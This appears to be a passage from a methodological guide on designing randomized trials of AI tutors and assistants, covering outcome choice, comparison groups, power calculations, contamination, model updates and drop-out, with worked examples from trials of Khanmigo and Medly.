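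Unassisted tests can also help employers choose between job candidates. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted work even if only one of them has learned from it. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that does not enforce limits on AI. Among most users, practice patterns that suggested AI use were associated with slower improvement, but this was not the case among those who had qualified for elite contests. One interpretation is that contests without AI select the people who use it to learn. However, the data are observational, and elite programmers differ from other users in many ways. Employers could still use unassisted tests in hiring and judge daily work done with AI.

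## Designing a trial of downstream effects

Researchers planning a trial of an AI assistant should start from the decision the trial is meant to inform. A law firm buying a drafting assistant may want to know whether the tool will improve this month's contracts, or whether junior lawyers who use it will be able to spot a bad clause by themselves in two years. A trial that answers one of these questions may not answer the other.

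| Question | Groups | Outcome | Timing | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help now? | AI; no AI | The assisted task, marked blind | During the task | Difference in assisted performance |
| Does the skill last? | AI during practice; no AI during practice | A new task without AI, marked by outsiders | Soon after practice, then weeks or months later | Difference in unassisted performance at each date |
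| What does adoption do? | Offer of the tool; usual practice, including any AI people already use | Results the organisation already cares about, such as exam scores or errors in finished work | End of a term or year | Intention-to-treat effect, counting non-users |
| How much comes from the AI? | Usual practice; same software without AI; software with AI | A task without AI | End of a term | Software with AI minus software without it |
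| Which feature matters? | Versions of the AI that differ in one feature | A task without AI | Weeks later | Difference between versions |

One trial can cover several rows of the table. Researchers who have recruited one group to do a task with AI and another to do it without can bring both groups back a month later, at little extra cost, to do a task without AI.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that a claim about a trial's result should name the people and the task, the AI they were assigned, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison condition and the period. A school would need these details, most of which are missing from a claim like "Khanmigo improves maths scores". A fuller claim for the Khanmigo trial would be that, among remedial maths students in 18 Tennessee middle schools, assignment to Khan Academy with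 Khanmigo raised test scores by about 0.06 SD a year (95% interval from −0.01 to 0.13) over two years, compared with usual remedial sessions.

### Three groups to isolate the AI

An AI tutor usually comes with new exercises, a laptop and a fixed time to practise. To separate the AI's effect from theirs, a trial needs one group with usual practice, one with the same software but no AI, and one with the software and the AI. Suppose the three groups average 50, 54 and 55 on a test taken without AI. The exercises, laptops and extra practice raised scores by 4 points, and the AI added 1. A trial without the group that had software but no AI, like the one in Tennessee, could measure only the combined gain of 5 points.

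The middle group must have the same devices and spend the same time on the same exercises. Equal time alone isn't enough. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial of Medly, an AI tutor for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils assigned to Medly had one half-hour activity a week on a science topic they had already been taught. The others had the same time to revise the topic however they liked, without Medly. The Medly group scored 0.33 SD higher on a short written test (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48).

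Medly's activities included practice in writing exam answers, which the test required. Some of the other pupils may have spent their half-hour rereading notes, which was less effective than practising recall on Roediger and Karpicke's delayed tests. A third group answering Medly's questions on paper, with a mark scheme, would have shown how much the AI added.

For some tools, it is hard to define "the same software without AI". A researcher interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot. A trial that takes away both measures something different from one that takes away only Copilot. The sensible comparison is usually whatever people would use if they didn't buy the new tool.

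Researchers can test two features at once by randomizing each separately, as Oreopoulos and colleagues did with the AI tutor and the three-in-a-row rule. Every student then contributes to the estimates for both features. Testing whether one feature works better alongside the other takes about four times as many students as detecting an equally large effect of either feature.

### Fixed or free time

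Trials that fix study time, as Contractor and Reyes did, show whether people learn more per minute with AI. Trials that let people stop when they like show what they learn when AI also changes how long they work. Suppose an assistant raises learning per minute by 20%, but people who have it stop after 70% of the usual time:

1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84

A trial that fixed study time would find a 20% gain in learning, while one that let students choose how long to study would find a 16% loss, and both results would be correct. The first design suits a tool for supervised lessons and the second a tool for homework. If students will use a tool in both settings, researchers could randomize the time limit as well as access to the AI.

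At work, people may spend the time an AI assistant saves them on something more valuable. A trial that leaves participants with free time should therefore record how they use it. If programmers using the assistant learn less about one library but finish early and learn another, a test on the first library alone would make the assistant look worse than it is.

### Tests and records of use

Testing students both right after practice and weeks later helps separate how much they learned from how much they forgot. If the AI group falls behind only on the later test, it learned as much at first but forgot more. However, the early test also gives students practice in recalling the material, which could change their later scores. Researchers can check for this by giving the early test to a random half of each group.

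The later test should come when people would need the skill, which for a school subject may mean the following year's course. Few trials have waited that long. OpenAI has worked with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research group to develop measures for tracking students' learning over time, and a randomized trial to validate them is under way. People should also have a reason to try on the test. If they earn the same for a blank answer as for a correct one, a drop in effort can look like a loss of skill.

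People with no stake in the tool should set and mark the test. In the Medly trial, class teachers checked an AI's marking and could have known which pupils had used Medly. At Maryland, the 30 instructors in the trial set the grades. A test written for the trial is still useful because it covers exactly what people practised, but a broad outside exam shows whether the gain matters beyond that topic. Even an outside exam can favour one tool, as MAP may have favoured Khan Academy in Tennessee, so a second one is a useful check. Oreopoulos and Low registered the state test partly for this reason.

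Logs can show whether people used the tool, for how long and for what. They are best used to explain an average effect, since a comparison of heavy and light users is no longer randomized. In the Medly trial, each extra question a pupil answered was associated with 0.18 more marks out of 35, after adjusting for earlier scores. Harrison and colleagues rightly do not call this an effect. They suggest measuring the effect of dosage by randomizing how much practice pupils are assigned. Researchers also need records of what the comparison group did, to know what the AI was compared with.

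### How many classes a trial needs

A trial has good statistical power if it is likely to detect an effect that really exists. The usual target is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For a trial that assigns whole classes, half of them to each group, the smallest effect that meets this target is approximately:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √[ (4 ÷ J) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n) × (1 − R²) ]

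| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| J | Classes in the trial, counting both groups | 50 |
| n | Students per class | 20 |
| ρ | Intraclass correlation: the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes, not between students in the same class | 0.15 |
| R² | Share of the variation that earlier scores explain | 0 or 0.6 |

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of reaching it. The 4 applies when the two groups are equal in size, and uneven groups make it larger.

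With no earlier scores, 50 classes of 20 can detect:

2.8 × √[ (4 ÷ 50) × (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 20) ] ≈ 0.35 SD

That is larger than the average effect of human tutoring in Nickow and colleagues' review. If earlier scores explain 60% of the variation, both between and within classes, the smallest detectable effect falls to 0.22 SD. Increasing class size from 20 to 40 students would lower it only to 0.21 SD, while running the trial with 100 classes of 20 would lower it to 0.16 SD.

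Solving the formula for J gives the number of classes needed to detect an effect as small as the 0.06 SD found in Tennessee:

J = 4 × 0.1925 × 0.4 × (2.8 ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 670 classes

Here 0.1925 is the value of ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n, and 0.4 is the share of the variation that earlier scores don't explain. That would be 13,400 students.

Assigning classes to the two groups within each school reduces the number of classes needed, because differences between schools then affect both groups equally. Suppose that of the 0.15, 0.10 reflects differences between schools and only 0.05 reflects differences between classes in the same school. The 0.1925 then falls to 0.0925, and the trial needs about 320 classes.

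Repeated tests also make estimates more precise. The Tennessee trial had only 53 clusters, but it assigned grades within schools and tested students over five terms. Each term's estimate had a standard error of about 0.03 SD, and pooling all five reduced this to 0.019. Five independent terms would have reduced it to about 0.014, but many of the same students appeared in several terms. Adjusting for earlier scores improved precision even more. Without it, the pooled standard error would have been 0.046, and the trial would have needed nearly six times as many grades to be equally precise.

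The estimated effect of one term had a standard error of 0.019, so the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 SD (2.8 × 0.019), far smaller than the 0.17 SD that *AI-Powered Tutoring*, the trial's registration, had planned for. The estimate for a whole school year had a standard error of 0.035, so the trial could reliably detect only a yearly effect of about 0.10 SD or more, and the estimate was 0.06 SD.

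Assigning individual students within each class reduces the required sample the most, because differences between classes no longer affect the comparison. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD would then take about 3,000 students instead of 13,400. Individual assignment is easy when the groups differ only in whether an AI button appears on the student's screen, though classmates can still share the AI's responses. It may also be the only practical way to isolate a small contribution from the AI. If the AI adds 0.02 SD to the effect of the software alone, a trial would need about 6,000 classes if it assigned whole classes, or 27,000 students if it assigned them individually.

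These figures assume the usual 5% threshold for significance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% for new claims about what AI does, to reduce false positives in a young field. At that threshold, the trial would need about 1,140 classes instead of 670. Neither the Khanmigo gain (p = 0.039) nor the exam loss in the Turkish trial (p of about 0.01) would be significant. The 0.5% threshold seems too strict for a school deciding whether to spend $15 per student, but it is more reasonable for a general claim that AI helps or harms learning.

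### When the comparison group has AI too

Keeping AI from a comparison group is harder than keeping a drug from one, because anyone can open a chatbot at home. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of American middle and high school students reported using AI for school. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemical and biological risks, warns that participants in the comparison group can use commercial AI "after hours". Search engines now include AI answers, so even a group allowed only a web search may get some AI help.

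This contamination can hide a real effect. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.20 SD and half of the comparison students get the same benefit from a chatbot at home. The measured difference falls to 0.10 SD, and detecting it takes four times as many classes. If home chatbots lower scores instead, as Strömberg and colleagues found in China, contamination makes the tutor look better than it is.

Whether students' use of ChatGPT at home is a problem for a trial depends on the research question. A school deciding whether to adopt a tutor needs to know what it adds for students who already have ChatGPT, so researchers should measure home use without restricting it. To study how AI itself affects learning, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use it.

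The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites, keeping the groups apart and paying participants to follow the rules. They also suggest letting participants admit, without penalty, after the study that they used AI. These measures work best in short experiments, because researchers can't supervise a teenager's phone for a year.

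Some of those researchers also exclude rule-breakers from the analysis. This is risky because students who turn to a forbidden chatbot may be the ones who were struggling, and removing them would then leave a stronger comparison group. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and separately report the result without rule-breakers.

Comparison students can also use the product being tested. In Tennessee they barely did, averaging less than ten seconds a week on Khan Academy, compared with about 30 minutes for students in the grades that used Khanmigo. These figures don't include time spent on ChatGPT.

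### Models that change during the trial

Changing the model behind a tutor can change how it teaches. When Khan Academy moved Khanmigo's exercise help from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 without rewriting the prompt, the tutor gave away final answers 97% less often and students sent about 10% more messages per conversation, according to Udeshi and colleagues. If such a switch happened halfway through a year-long trial, the measured effect would be an average of the effects of two rather different tutors.

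An AI model may change during a trial without any announcement. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a planned cybersecurity study had started refusing far more requests while keeping the same name. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the other group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If the update reaches some participants earlier than others, people in the same group receive different treatments.

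Researchers studying a particular feature should ask the developer for a fixed version that stays available until the trial ends. If they are studying adoption, fixing the version may be a mistake because a school that buys the tutor will get the updates, so they should let the product change and record the date of every update.

Even a well-controlled trial may test a tool that is no longer sold by the time the results appear. Trials stay useful longer if they test something likely to outlast the model, such as whether students should get an answer or a hint. Harrison and colleagues similarly distinguish a tutor's underlying technology, which changes quickly, from its teaching functions and aims, which change more slowly. But a better model can also change how well a teaching method works, so researchers should repeat important trials.

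*StudentBench* added new AI tutors to the trial as companies released them, while continuing to assign other students to human tutors or no tutoring, so it didn't need a new trial for each model. Students assigned to a tutor added in August should be compared only with others who joined from August onwards, because earlier recruits may have differed. Results came quickly partly because students took the final test straight after a one-hour session. With a test three months later, results for each new model would take at least three months.

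### Novelty and drop-out

People know when they are using AI, so a trial can't hide who has it the way a drug trial can with a placebo. Some of the effect may come from excitement or high expectations, and may fade. But people can take months to learn to use AI well, so a short trial may understate the benefit.

A staggered start can help show how a tutor's effect changes the longer classes use it. For example, a district could randomly assign a third of its classes to get a tutor in September, a third in January and the rest the following autumn. In spring, researchers could compare the progress of the classes that started in January with that of the classes that started in September. Many organisations already introduce new software in stages, so randomising the order adds little work.

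Drop-out becomes a bigger problem as people come to rely on AI. In its second trial with software developers, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Randomly assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but the keenest AI users might then refuse to take part.

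METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which the researchers choose the tasks. Researchers could also let everyone keep the AI they already use and randomize only access to a newer tool. Few people would refuse to join such a trial, but it would not measure the effect of AI compared with no AI.

When people do drop out, researchers can work out how much it could matter. In the Medly trial, 33.2% of comparison pupils missed the final test, against 27.7% of Medly pupils. Perhaps Medly kept some pupils in the trial who would otherwise have left. They would make up about 7.6% of the Medly pupils who took the test:

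(72.3 − 66.8) ÷ 72.3 ≈ 0.076

In the worst case, these pupils were the top scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 7.6% lowers the Medly group's average by about 0.15 SD, which would leave an effect of a little under 0.2 SD. This calculation assumes Medly did not also drive some pupils away. If the two groups lost different kinds of pupils, the true effect could be even smaller.

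### Rapid experiments on live platforms

The Tennessee trial took two school years, during which Khan Academy changed how Khanmigo appeared on the screen. Harrison and colleagues argue that when trials take this long, schools are pushed towards weaker evidence, such as usage figures and companies' own claims. They propose that teachers run many small randomized trials, repeated as the product changes, with the results pooled. Software assigns the pupils and analyses the scores, so teachers don't need statistical training. Harrison and colleagues use the Medly trial as their example.

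Small trials can be precise. The Medly trial assigned pupils individually, and the 644 who took the final test were enough to detect an effect of about 0.21 SD. That is slightly smaller than the effect detectable with 1,000 students in 50 randomly assigned classes, even with good data on earlier scores. But repeating a four-week trial ten times would give a precise estimate of the effect after four weeks and would not show the effect after a year. Companies could also publish only the trials that went well, and Medly paid for its own evaluation. Publicly registering every trial before it starts would make the pooled results much more believable.

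Khan Academy's live experiments are faster still, at one or two weeks each. Udeshi and colleagues report that their intuitions about what would work were often wrong, which is a good reason to test many ideas quickly. The experiments are fast because they measure whether students answer the next item correctly, a proxy that may not predict later learning.

A fast result may also be temporary. When Khan Academy makes Khanmigo better at withholding answers, some students soon find new ways to get them, and part of the improvement disappears. A two-week experiment that ends before students find these workarounds will overstate the benefit.

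Running many experiments also produces false successes. If a company tested 40 changes that had no effect, about two would still look significant at the 5% level on any one measure, and about one of those would look like an improvement. The company can repeat an experiment with new students before adopting a change permanently.

A live platform could keep its rapid experiments and still measure learning over a year. Suppose 100,000 students use a practice website. The company randomly chooses 5,000 of them, within classes, to have the software without AI all year, and runs its usual experiments on the other 95,000. At the end of the year, it compares the two groups' scores on an outside exam. Under the same assumptions as before, the smallest detectable effect would be:

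2.8 × √[ 0.34 × (1 ÷ 5,000 + 1 ÷ 95,000) ] ≈ 0.024 SD

The 0.34 is the variation within classes that earlier scores don't explain (0.85 × 0.4). The trial would measure the effect of the AI as it changed over the year, not of any one version, and students without it could still use a chatbot at home. The company would also need schools to share exam scores. Some parents may object to leaving 5,000 children without the AI, but nobody knows whether it would help them until someone runs such a trial.
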